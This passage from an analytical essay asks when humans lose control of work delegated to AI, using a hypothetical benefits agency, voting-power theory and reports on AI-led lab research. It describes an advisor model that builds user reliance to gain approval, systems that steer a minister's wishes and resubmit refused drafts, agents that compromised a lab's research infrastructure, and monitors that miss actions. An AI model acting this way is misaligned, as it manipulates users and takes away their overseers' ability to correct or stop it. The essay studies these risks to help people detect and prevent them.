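The criticism is fair, and the cause of the match matters at the agency too. An earlier minister may have told the system what the rules were for, the supplier may have trained it to please ministers in general, or the present minister may have come to like whatever it drafts. Any of these could produce a 98 per cent match, and none of them shows what would happen if the minister disagreed.

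### Winning votes and deciding them

In 1946, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out a more exact version of this distinction for votes. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) explain it in *A Priori Voting Power*. It assumes that every member of a committee votes yes or no by tossing a coin. Penrose's first quantity, *r*, is how often a member is on the winning side. His second, ψ, is how often a member is decisive, meaning that switching their vote would have changed the result.

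In a committee of three that decides by majority, the other two members can vote in four equally likely ways. You lose only if both oppose you, so the probability that you are on the winning side (*r*) is 75 per cent. Your vote changes the result only if they split, so the probability that your vote is decisive (ψ) is 50 per cent. In general, ψ = 2*r* − 1, because a member whose vote makes no difference is still on the winning side half the time.

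From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. Luxembourg had one vote, every other member had an even number, and a proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side in 32 of the 64 ways the six members could split for and against a proposal.

Felsenthal and Machover also describe ψ as a price. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a committee passes a proposal and lose £1 million if it doesn't, and you know nothing about the members' views. One member's vote is then worth up to ψ million pounds to you, which is £500,000 in the committee of three and nothing in Luxembourg's case. Similarly, if a charity that wanted kinder benefit rules in year 8 would do better to lobby the supplier's engineers than the minister, the minister's choice probably has little effect on the rules.

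Penrose's formula shouldn't be applied to the minister's own record, though. Suppose the minister signs 100 drafts, 98 of which match what the minister would have chosen anyway. Suppose also that refusing a draft changes nothing, because it comes back reworded until someone signs it. The minister then succeeds 98 per cent of the time and is never decisive, but the formula would give a decisiveness of 96 per cent. The formula works only if people who can't affect a result agree with it half the time, and this minister nearly always agrees.

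### Control held in reserve

In a second version of this case, the minister still signs the same 100 drafts and still likes 98 of them. The one difference is that refusing any draft would have kept the old rules in force, and asking for a different rule would have produced one.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of control explains why the change matters. *Democratic control* (Pettit, 2013) argues that people control a state if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Influence without direction isn't enough. Someone who runs into a junction waving their arms affects the traffic, but a police officer who waves cars through in turn controls it.

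People can have this kind of control without using it, as the owner of a thermostat does. *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* (Ingham, 2016) gives the example of an autocrat who takes no interest in monetary policy. The head of the central bank would adopt any policy the autocrat wanted, for fear of being dismissed, so the autocrat controls monetary policy without having an opinion about it.

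Ingham adds that a person must at least be capable of having a will to have control. An autocrat in a coma controls nothing, even if the banker would obey any order. This limits how far the minister can rely on control in reserve. A minister who can't tell what a draft does may be unable to form a wish about its details, but could still have a wish about its effects, such as wanting no family to lose its home.

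An unused power leaves no trace, so the assessor has to try it out. The ministry could write eight different purposes for the rules, such as helping carers or cutting the budget by 5 per cent, and draw one by lot for each of 24 trial drafts. Auditors who didn't know which purpose had been drawn would work out by hand how each draft treated a sample of households, then guess its purpose. By chance they would get about three right, and ten or more less than one time in a thousand. A high score would show that the drafts change when the instruction changes, but not that the system treats real instructions the same way, since the system might be able to recognise a trial.

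### Counting who can decide

The example so far has involved one minister and one system. When groups make decisions, people can lose their influence by being outnumbered. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn members' preferences into decisions.

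Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

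They describe three ways for AI to reduce human influence:

- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in decisions.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who is in the decisive groups.
- Agenda control: AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

All three occur at the agency. The caseworkers stopped deciding claims, the AI system started deciding them, and the same system now determines which rules the minister sees.

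#### A committee that admits AI members

Suppose five people run a committee by majority vote and choose to admit AI members, each with one vote. A proposal needs more than half of all votes to pass, so a tie defeats it. The last two columns give Penrose's measure for one human member, first if every member votes independently, and then if the AI members always vote together.

| AI members | Votes needed | Can the humans decide alone? | Can the AIs decide alone? | One human is decisive (all independent) | One human is decisive (AIs vote together) |
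|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Yes, any three | – | 37.5% | – |
| 4 | 5 | Yes, if all five agree | No | 27% | 6% |
| 5 | 6 | No | No | 25% | 3% |
| 6 | 6 | No | Yes, if all six agree | 25% | 0% |

With four AI members, the humans can still do anything they all agree on, including expelling the AIs. Once a fifth AI joins, each side can block the other, and the humans need at least one AI's vote to get back to an all-human committee. The humans have therefore lost the power to undo the change, although the AIs can't decide alone until a sixth joins.

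The human members might not notice, because if everyone votes independently, the chance that one person's vote is decisive barely changes as the number of AI members rises from four to six. If the AIs are copies of one model and always vote alike, that chance has already fallen to 6 per cent when there are four of them. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the AI members vote independently, as well as how many there are.

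One might wonder why the five would vote for this. Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026), in *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*, study groups that vote on their own membership. Their members don't look ahead, and support a change if it would bring the group's decision closer to what they want now. If all disagreements lie on one scale, such as how generous benefits should be, and the group always adopts the middle view, no change of membership can win a majority. With two or more separate issues, this stability is no longer guaranteed. A majority might then admit AI members to win today's argument without considering who will win later ones. (A real committee might also admit them just to share the work.)

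#### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee reaches this state with its sixth AI member if the AIs always vote as one. If the six AIs vote independently, there are 462 minimal decisive coalitions. The committee then seems very far from the end state, even though the AIs could outvote the humans whenever they agreed.

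In an interview for RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says one reason such a state would be hard to leave is that the AI systems would have to choose to give power back. A mathematical result by Gafni (2025) is consistent with this. Gafni asks which voting rules would survive if a group used its current rule to vote on replacing it. In one version of the problem, only dictatorship always survives. It survives because the dictator, who would lose by the change, has the only vote that counts. Gafni also considers other assumptions about what voters expect and how they break ties, so this isn't a general law of politics.

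The end state doesn't by itself show that humans have lost control, because it depends only on how many minimal coalitions there are. Five people who act only by unanimous agreement also have a single minimal coalition, as does a human dictator. The assessor therefore also has to check who is in the coalition.

A bigger problem is deciding what to count. Anyone who worked out the agency's coalitions from the statutes would find that the minister alone decides the eligibility rules in both year 0 and year 8. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas. That would help the committee, where requiring two humans in every majority would stop the AIs from deciding alone. But at the agency, the minister's signature already satisfies any such requirement.

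Boudreaux suggests watching trends that are closer to actual control, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. Override rates mean little, though, unless the system's error rate is also known. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

### Choosing from someone else's list

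Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people don't know about the options that an AI system leaves out. Agenda control can also leave a person fully decisive. If the minister chooses between two drafts and the chosen one becomes law, every choice the minister makes changes the result.

Empowerment, a measure from research on artificial agents, captures part of what is missing. It is the most information that someone's choices can carry about what happens next. With eight drafts that lead to eight different outcomes, the minister has 3 bits of empowerment, because someone who saw only the outcome could answer three yes-or-no questions about which draft the minister chose. Two drafts with different outcomes give 1 bit, and a single draft gives 0. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes, so eight drafts that lead to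 only two different outcomes for claimants give 1 bit.

These figures leave out refusal. If refusing the single draft in year 8 would keep the old rules in force, the minister can still bring about two outcomes and has 1 bit. If the draft would simply come back, the minister has 0 bits. Unreliable execution also lowers the figure. If the agency applied the wrong one of two drafts one time in ten, the minister's 1 bit would fall to about 0.53, and if it did so half the time, to zero.

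Empowerment doesn't measure how good the options are, which is what whoever sets the agenda has the most power over. Suppose the minister would rank eight possible drafts from best to worst, but the AI system shows the minister only two. If the system offers the seventh-ranked draft alongside the eighth, the minister will freely choose the seventh. The system can get any draft adopted by pairing it with one the minister likes less, so the only draft it can't get adopted is the one the minister likes least.

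A real veto limits how much the system can influence the outcome by choosing which drafts the minister sees, because it can then get only drafts that the minister prefers to the existing rules. The power to add an option limits it much more. If the minister can say "show me one that protects carers" and receive a draft that does, it matters far less which two drafts the system chose to present. An assessor should therefore count the options the minister could obtain as well as those already offered. A minister in year 8 with one draft and a few independent drafters to call on could have more control than a minister in year 6 with eight drafts and no way to get a ninth.

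### When advice becomes a habit

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows mathematically how people can gradually lose control to an AI system that offers every option and only advises on them, even though they can always ignore the advice. In the paper's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone.

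Oberman writes ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next according to

ε<sub>next</sub> = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. An advisor can therefore increase its own future influence by what it says today.

To say how much power the person loses, Oberman first sets four conditions for a measure of power:

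- It must not depend on a guess about which goals people are likely to have.
- It must measure "steering, not luck", so a person doesn't gain power just because the available outcomes happen to be good.
- It must give the advisor zero power if its messages have no effect, and the power of someone acting directly if the person follows them all.
- It must allow subtraction, so that one can say how much less a person can now attain than at the start.

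Empowerment fails the last of these because it counts the outcomes a person can select, and that count doesn't measure how much the person has lost by their own standards.

Oberman instead measures a person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the advisor says. Suppose that each day someone can do a hard task worth 1 to them or an easy task worth 0. If they follow advice on 30 per cent of days and the advisor always recommends the easy task, they can guarantee an average of only 0.7, so the power they lose in this example is 0.3, which is exactly ε.

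#### When building reliance pays

Oberman considers whether an advisor rewarded for users' approval would try to increase ε. He assumes that people who rely on an advisor approve of it more. In his numerical example, a message designed to build reliance is slightly less useful, so it immediately lowers approval by 0.1. It then raises approval by up to 0.01 in every later round, and the advisor values each round 5 per cent less than the one before.

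In a session of 15 rounds, a reliance-building message sent in the first round can benefit the advisor in the 14 later rounds. The total gain is about 0.097, which is less than the advisor loses by sending the message. In a session of 16 rounds, the gain rises to about 0.102, which is more than the loss. The advisor's best strategy is therefore to give honest help in sessions of 15 rounds and to start building reliance in sessions of 16. If nothing ever reset the relationship, the advisor would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time.

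Checking an advisor's influence once, when people start using it, therefore guarantees very little. A fixed cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose, and wiping the advisor's influence often enough removes the reason to build it up, but neither undoes the effects of earlier advice.

The agency has a natural reset when ministers change. A new minister may not share the old one's habit of agreeing with the system, but inherits a ministry that can no longer write rules. Oberman notes that a reset doesn't restore lost skill. The ministry could create a cap by having people write one rule in five without the system's help.

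These results are proofs about a deliberately simple model, not observations of real users. The model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a strange suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. It also omits changes in what people want, which Oberman leaves for future work.

### If the AI would follow any change of mind

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the minister has lost anything, if the AI system is so well aligned that it would change course whenever people changed their minds. The next draft would favour carers if the minister wanted it to, and voters who wanted a flat payment for everyone would have one within weeks. Outcomes would depend on human wishes as closely as they ever have, and perhaps more closely, because in year 0 an order had to pass through 4,000 caseworkers who could misread it or quietly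 ignore it.

This is a strong objection, because it relies on the same idea of control as the tests above. Ingham's autocrat controls the central bank for this reason, even without giving it an order. Pettit gives a similar example in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019). You spend too much on impulsive weekend trips, so you give a friend your passport and tell them to return it only at a week's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, they are using power over you on terms you set, without imposing a will of their own.

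The usual reply is that the wishes may have come from the system. Ingham imagines an adviser so persuasive that the autocrat always ends up wanting what the adviser wants. The autocrat still controls policy, but the adviser controls the autocrat's will and, through it, policy. At the agency, the minister's wish to favour carers might come from a briefing that the AI system wrote, using its own forecasts, about problems it had picked out. Lukes and Haglund similarly criticise Barry and Dowding, arguing that powerful people can affect what others believe their own interests to be. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that AI systems that do what people intend can increasingly affect what people choose, and that designers should therefore make preserving human agency a goal in its own right.

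If any outside influence on a wish were enough, though, the reply would apply far too widely, because ministers have always got their views from officials, newspapers and friends. Ingham separates influence from control. An adviser who supplies facts has influence, but controls someone's will only if that person would come to want whatever the adviser wanted them to want. Ingham thinks politicians are unlikely to control public opinion in this way as long as they have to compete with each other.

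The agency may lack competing views, because one system writes the drafts, the forecasts and possibly the briefings. Charities and opposition parties could offer other views, but they would be less able to if they got their analysis from the same model.

It also matters whether the system has an aim. If it steers the minister towards drafts that are easy to approve, because its developers rewarded approval, it is directing the minister's wishes much as Ingham's adviser does. If it has no such aim, it may still change what the minister wants, but only in the way that the person waving their arms changes the traffic. Nobody would then be controlling the minister's wishes, and those wishes would still decide the rules.

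The ministry could also test for this by giving two groups of advisers the same facts about claimants and having the system brief one group in favour of carers and the other in favour of young families. If each group ended up wanting what its briefing recommended, and swapping the briefings swapped the results, the system would be able to direct their wishes. If the advisers mostly kept their own views, or changed them only when the briefing contained a good argument, the system would at most influence them. A third group that received no briefing would show what advisers wanted without the system.

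The objection also assumes that the system will keep responding. By Oberman's measure, which assumes the least helpful advice possible, a minister who relies completely on the system can guarantee almost nothing, however faithful it is. That seems too strict a test of whether people have control today, because it would count relying on a loyal assistant as a loss of control. Pettit's passport example suggests a better standard. You are still in charge because the friend holding your passport is bound by your terms, but you would not be if the friend could decide to keep it. The equivalent for the minister is being able to correct or replace the system if it stopped following instructions.

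On balance, the objection succeeds if two conditions are met. Delegating to a system that reliably follows people's changing wishes isn't a loss of control over the results, even if the system does all the work and nobody ever overrules it. But there must be evidence from trials that the system would follow those wishes, and at least some of the wishes must come from somewhere other than the system. In year 6 the agency could probably have met both conditions, since the minister had several drafts to compare and the ministry had only just stopped writing its own rules. By year 8 the drafts may be just as responsive, but it is less clear where a minister who sees only one draft would get a different idea.

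## Combining the tests and dating the loss

A minister who could take the agency back but can't tell when to do so passes one test and fails another. Somebody then has to decide whether the results together amount to a loss of control and, if so, when it happened. The method used to combine the results can move that date by several years.

### Why one test isn't enough

Each of the four tests can pass someone who has no control and fail someone who has it.

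| Test | Passes, though control is missing | Fails, though control remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | An owner could take a shop back tomorrow, but doesn't know that the manager has changed all the prices | A city can't go back to carrying water by hand, but its engineers can set the pressure |
| Veto | A tenant can refuse any flat the council offers, but can't get one near work | Shareholders can't block a purchase, but can dismiss the board that made it |
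| Understanding | A prisoner knows how every lock works | A taxi passenger doesn't know the streets, but arrives at the address they gave |
| Dependence on choices | A driver on ice changes the car's path with every turn of the wheel, but can't steer it | In a 5–0 vote no member could have changed the result alone, but the five together decided it |

Of the tests, dependence comes closest to being sufficient on its own. If the result must also change in the direction people choose, the test nearly restates what actual control is. But it only covers control at one point in time. A minister may get every rule they ask for from a system that nobody could replace, and would have no way to keep control if the system stopped responding.

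### Three rules for combining them

Comparing the tests requires a few more assumptions about the agency. Suppose that the approvers in year 4 miss most planted errors. Parliament would tolerate at most 18 months of rough, flat payments while recruits trained. In year 6 the minister's office can predict how a draft would treat only 12 of 20 households, and the pass mark is 14. By year 8 a new instruction no longer changes the draft, a refused draft comes back reworded until someone signs it, and no rival system is ready.

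| | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Reversibility | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Understanding | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Dependence on choices | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Share of tests passed | 100% | 75% | 25% | 0% |

People lost control of the agency in year 4 if failing any one test counts as loss, and in year 8 if loss requires failing all four. Using the reversibility test alone gives year 6, as does counting a score below half as loss.

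The any-failure rule is good for warnings, because it rarely misses anything. Suppose each test overlooks a real failure one time in five, and the tests make their mistakes independently. If all four powers have gone, the any-failure rule will miss this about once in 600 times and the all-failure rule 59 per cent of the time. The any-failure rule pays for this with false alarms. If each test wrongly fails one in ten of the people who are in control, the any-failure rule will accuse 34 per cent of them, and the all-failure rule one in 10,000. (In practice the same auditors would probably run all four tests and make related mistakes, so the two rules would differ less than this.)

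The all-failure rule therefore suits a claim with drastic consequences, such as declaring an emergency in which Parliament suspends the rules and pays everyone a flat amount. It would be a poor reason to delay action, though, because by the time the agency meets it, people can no longer take back control.

For assigning blame, the date when reversibility failed is more useful. Whoever cut the staff from 600 to 60 made the handover irreversible when they could still have decided otherwise. The minister who accepted a single draft in year 8 may have inherited a ministry that could not produce an alternative. Blame also depends on what people could have known, so anyone who had seen the results of the failed veto in year 4 would be more to blame.

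A score is useful for tracking one agency over time, since a fall from 75 to 25 per cent matters whether or not it is called a loss of control. It is a bad trigger for a legal duty because the date of loss depends on how the tests are weighted. Counting understanding separately also counts some failures twice. If the assessor drops understanding and gives dependence double weight, the score in year 6 is exactly half, and the date depends on whether half is low enough. An average can also hide a complete failure on one test, since full marks on three tests and zero on the fourth give the same score as 75 per cent on all four.

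All of these dates treat the agency as one function, which is misleading. The veto that failed in year 4 was the approvers' veto over claims. People still wrote every eligibility rule that year, so they had not lost control of the rules, even under the strictest way of combining the tests. The earliest possible date for that loss is year 6.

### No single step looks like the loss

Between years 0 and 6 the agency cut its experienced staff from 4,000 to 60. Based on the training figures used for the reversibility test, the first dismissal added about an hour to the time needed to rebuild the workforce, and the last added a little over three days. No single one of those 3,940 dismissals can be identified as the point where control ended.

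In an old puzzle, taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap. Repeated often enough, that reasoning makes a single grain a heap, which is absurd. So the fact that no single step made the difference doesn't show that nothing changed.

One well-known response, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, is that a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise. This works quite well here. Under every rule above, people controlled the agency in year 2 and had lost control by year 8, so both statements are true. The rules give different answers for years 4 and 6, so no statement that picks one of those years as the date is simply true or false. An accurate report gives the range "between year 4 and year 8" and states the rule behind any narrower date. People can still argue about which rules are reasonable, so the ends of the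 range are a little vague too.

Robert Nozick's "Tale of the Slave", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), adds a different warning. In it, you begin as the slave of a brutal master. He becomes kinder, then lets his slaves work for wages in the city and keeps three-sevenths of what they earn. Later he hands his powers to his 10,000 other slaves, who vote on everything, including what you may do. They let you argue with them, then let you cast a vote that they look at only if they tie, and finally count your vote with theirs. Nozick asks which step made it no longer the tale of a slave.

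The last step changes only your status, from outsider to voter, because with 10,000 other voters your vote matters only in a tie, both before and after that step. If the others voted by tossing coins, a tie would happen about 0.8 per cent of the time. A change of title and a change of power can therefore come at different steps, or one can come without the other. The agency is the reverse case, because power changes while the minister keeps the title throughout.

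Nozick wanted readers to doubt that a vote makes a citizen free, but what his tale shows about control also depends on whose control is in question. You, the slave in the tale, have almost none at the end. The 10,000 took over everything the master had, so for them the tale has a fairly clear turning point. At the agency, by contrast, nobody gained the control that the minister lost, unless the supplier did.

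Neither puzzle explains why sensible people would keep going, but Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) does. Someone wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week they may turn it up by one setting, an increase too small to feel, and receive $10,000. They can never turn it down. Each step looks like free money, yet at the highest settings they would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

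Quinn's remedy is to choose a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keep to it, even though one more step would look as harmless as the last. Parliament could have done this in year 0 by setting a minimum of, say, 600 experienced caseworkers. It would then need to refuse a further cut in year 5, even when a manager correctly said that 599 would do just as well. Parliament knew less in year 0 than it would later, so its number might be wrong. It could therefore allow the minimum to be changed by a vote on the whole arrangement, but not on the ground that one more cut is small.

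The agency's position is better than the self-torturer's because its early steps were reversible and some of its steps were large enough to notice.

### The last chance and the moment of noticing

People's last chance to turn back often comes before they lose control, and usually before they notice the loss.

If Parliament will accept 18 months of rough payments, the agency needs at least 272 experienced staff to rebuild within that time. Suppose the ministry cut staff evenly from 600 to 60 between years 4 and 6. Staffing fell to 272 after about 15 months, at year 5.2. If Parliament needs six months to reach a decision and the cuts continue meanwhile, someone has to raise the alarm by year 4.7. A warning based on the failed veto in year 4 would arrive in time, but one based on the failed reversibility test in year 6 would not.

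People may notice the loss only when somebody, perhaps a new minister in year 10, wants a result that the system won't produce. That would be nearly five years after the last chance. Newspapers would probably report that the government lost control of benefits in year 10, because that is when the row happened.

Humans can lose control without anyone noticing, just as a smoke alarm's battery can be flat for months before there is a fire.

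### Lost influence with no way to restore it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) combines two of these ideas in its definition of permanent human disempowerment. The definition requires that humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, but people could be numerous and well off and still meet both conditions.

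The paper describes meaningful agency as a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. These three abilities correspond closely to the tests of dependence, veto and reversibility. The definition doesn't require people to understand every part of the infrastructure.

It also distinguishes how much influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will avoid losing it for good. The agency in year 6 would score fairly high on influence, because the minister still chooses among drafts that respond to instructions, but low on the probability, because the staff who could take over have gone. People in a country under a short military occupation might have little influence now but a high probability of avoiding permanent loss. The paper doesn't calibrate the influence scale, so it can't yet be used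 for measurement, only as a way of thinking about influence.

Requiring both conditions correctly rules out loss of control in two awkward cases. The city that can't go back to carrying water by hand has kept its influence over the supply. A minister who has stopped reading drafts, but could hire good drafters next month, has a realistic way back.

The word "permanently" in the definition causes problems, however. Sixty caseworkers could rebuild the agency's workforce in 2.3 years if claimants could wait that long, so the agency doesn't meet the literal definition even in year 8. That would seem strange to a family that had gone hungry for two years. People living through a loss could also only estimate whether it was permanent because, as the paper says, failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Requiring permanence is reasonable in a paper about the end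 of humanity's prospects, but it doesn't help anyone who has to report on a ministry this year.

The definition also concerns humanity as a whole and leaves open how influence is shared among people, so it might not apply if a single dictator still had influence.

### AI research at leading laboratories

AI research is one real function that companies are handing over quickly and with their managers' approval. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. Claude models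 also rated the work and put none of it in the fully autonomous category.

Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents, working without help, complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at watching training runs 79 per cent of the time, but fail three-quarters of the time at complex code for running models. Longer tasks need more help, and in September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

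METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

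None of these numbers measures control, because a laboratory could hand over all its coding and still get exactly the models it wanted. The tests need different evidence, and only some of it is public.

| Test | Public evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | OpenAI halted some training in July 2026 | How many harmful actions reviewers and monitors miss |
| Reversibility | People at Anthropic wrote nearly all the code until early 2025 | Whether they could resume, and what the delay would cost |
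| Understanding | A few remarks by staff | Whether research leaders can predict what a change will do |
| Dependence on choices | Both companies say that people choose the problems | Where the ideas come from, and whether other choices would bring other results |

The best evidence concerns the power to stop. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release. Its managers could therefore refuse and enforce the refusal, at least temporarily, although they learned of the compromise only afterwards.

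People mostly rely on other AI systems to check single actions. In August, Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 21,000 agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review roughly the top 50. Neither count measures the share of harmful actions that got through.

There is much less evidence on reversibility. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, but other models used about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed. The restriction probably achieved OpenAI's goal of moving Astra to more secure environments, but it hardly changed the total amount of training.

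Nobody in that episode took work back from AI. Some of the human practices that would make this easier are already fading. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments, and as attendance fell, one team stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months. But people who wrote code for years and stopped recently could take the work back much more easily than the agency's auditors could. The larger obstacle may be that a company working by hand would fall behind its rivals.

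OpenAI observes that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write, but this is weak evidence that research still follows human choices, since a ten-word plan can direct a thousand experiments. In an Anthropic trial, people plainly set the direction by choosing a safety problem and writing the scoring rules, while Claude agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97 per cent of the target performance gap, against 23 per cent for two human researchers. Anthropic also examined 129 moments when a researcher was about to go off course, and Claude's best model proposed a better next step in 64 per cent of them. That result is limited because another Claude did the judging and the company picked moments when the human had chosen badly. Still, the better such suggestions get, the more sensible it is to accept them, and the minister's habit of signing drafts could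 begin in the same way.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measurements that could provide better evidence, and they think these work best in combination. One has an AI system try to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counts how often the company's safeguards catch it, much like planting errors among claims. Others would record how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and which actions it may take without human approval. None of the 14 directly measures whether people could take the work back. The closest is a comparison of human-only, AI-only and mixed teams on the same tasks. If companies repeated it every year with their own staff, a falling score for the human-only teams would be an early sign that people were losing the ability to take the work back.

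The public record therefore doesn't show that the laboratories' managers have lost control of AI research. Under the all-failure rule, OpenAI's managers had not lost control in July, because they stopped some of the training. Under the any-failure rule, nobody outside the laboratories can say whether managers have lost control, because one failed test would be enough and most of the results aren't public. METR saw more than the public can, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which would help with all four tests if the evaluators were free to publish.

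The laboratories have also shown how hard it is to notice a threshold while passing it. Nearly four months after 15 July, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on that date posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In early November Anthropic said it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's findings that it already had, and in an amended securities filing on 10 November the company said that it had, based on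 what it expected from future models. These thresholds measure risk and speed rather than control, but if people who wrote a threshold and were watching for it can be months late in recognising that they have crossed it, a ministry that never wrote one will probably do worse.

### A definition with parts to check

The following definition keeps the two conditions from the failure-mode paper but replaces permanence with something people can check at the time. A person or body has lost control of a function if:

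1. at some earlier date, they could make it go the way they chose;
2. now, if they wanted a different and achievable result, they mostly couldn't get it, whether by refusing, giving new instructions or replacing whatever does the work;
3. they couldn't restore that ability in the time available and at a cost that the people affected would bear if the system were doing serious harm.

The combined test leaves out approval, because approval determines only whether someone took control wrongfully. It also leaves out understanding, though someone who lacks understanding will usually fail the second part. The veto counts as one way of getting a different result.

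People can check the first part against records. To test the second, they can give the system randomly chosen purposes, plant errors, and see what happens after a refusal. To test the third, they can practise returning authority to people in one district, estimate how long a full return would take, and compare that with a limit Parliament has set beforehand.

The last two parts give four possible findings.

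| | People could restore control | People couldn't restore control |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices still change the result** | In control (years 0 to 4) | In control, but only while the system keeps responding (year 6) |
| **Choices no longer change the result** | A lapse | Control lost (year 8) |

Any report should name the year 6 finding separately, because it is the last one in which the minister can still get results by asking, and the ministry could use the time while this is true to rebuild. For the eligibility rules alone, year 8 could still count as a lapse if people can read the system's records well enough to start drafting again. If only the system can read the records, the minister has lost control of the rules.

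"Mostly" and "bear" are vague and need numerical thresholds, and two parliaments might choose different ones. That is tolerable because each can choose its thresholds in advance and publish them.

The weakest point is the "different and achievable result" in the second part. A trial covers only the wishes somebody thinks to try. The system may respond correctly to a minister who asks for help for carers or a smaller budget, but fail on a request that nobody in the ministry has made for years, perhaps because the system's own briefings never raised it. The ministry could catch some of these failures by asking claimants, former caseworkers and opposition parties to write the test wishes, as long as their ideas didn't come from the same system.
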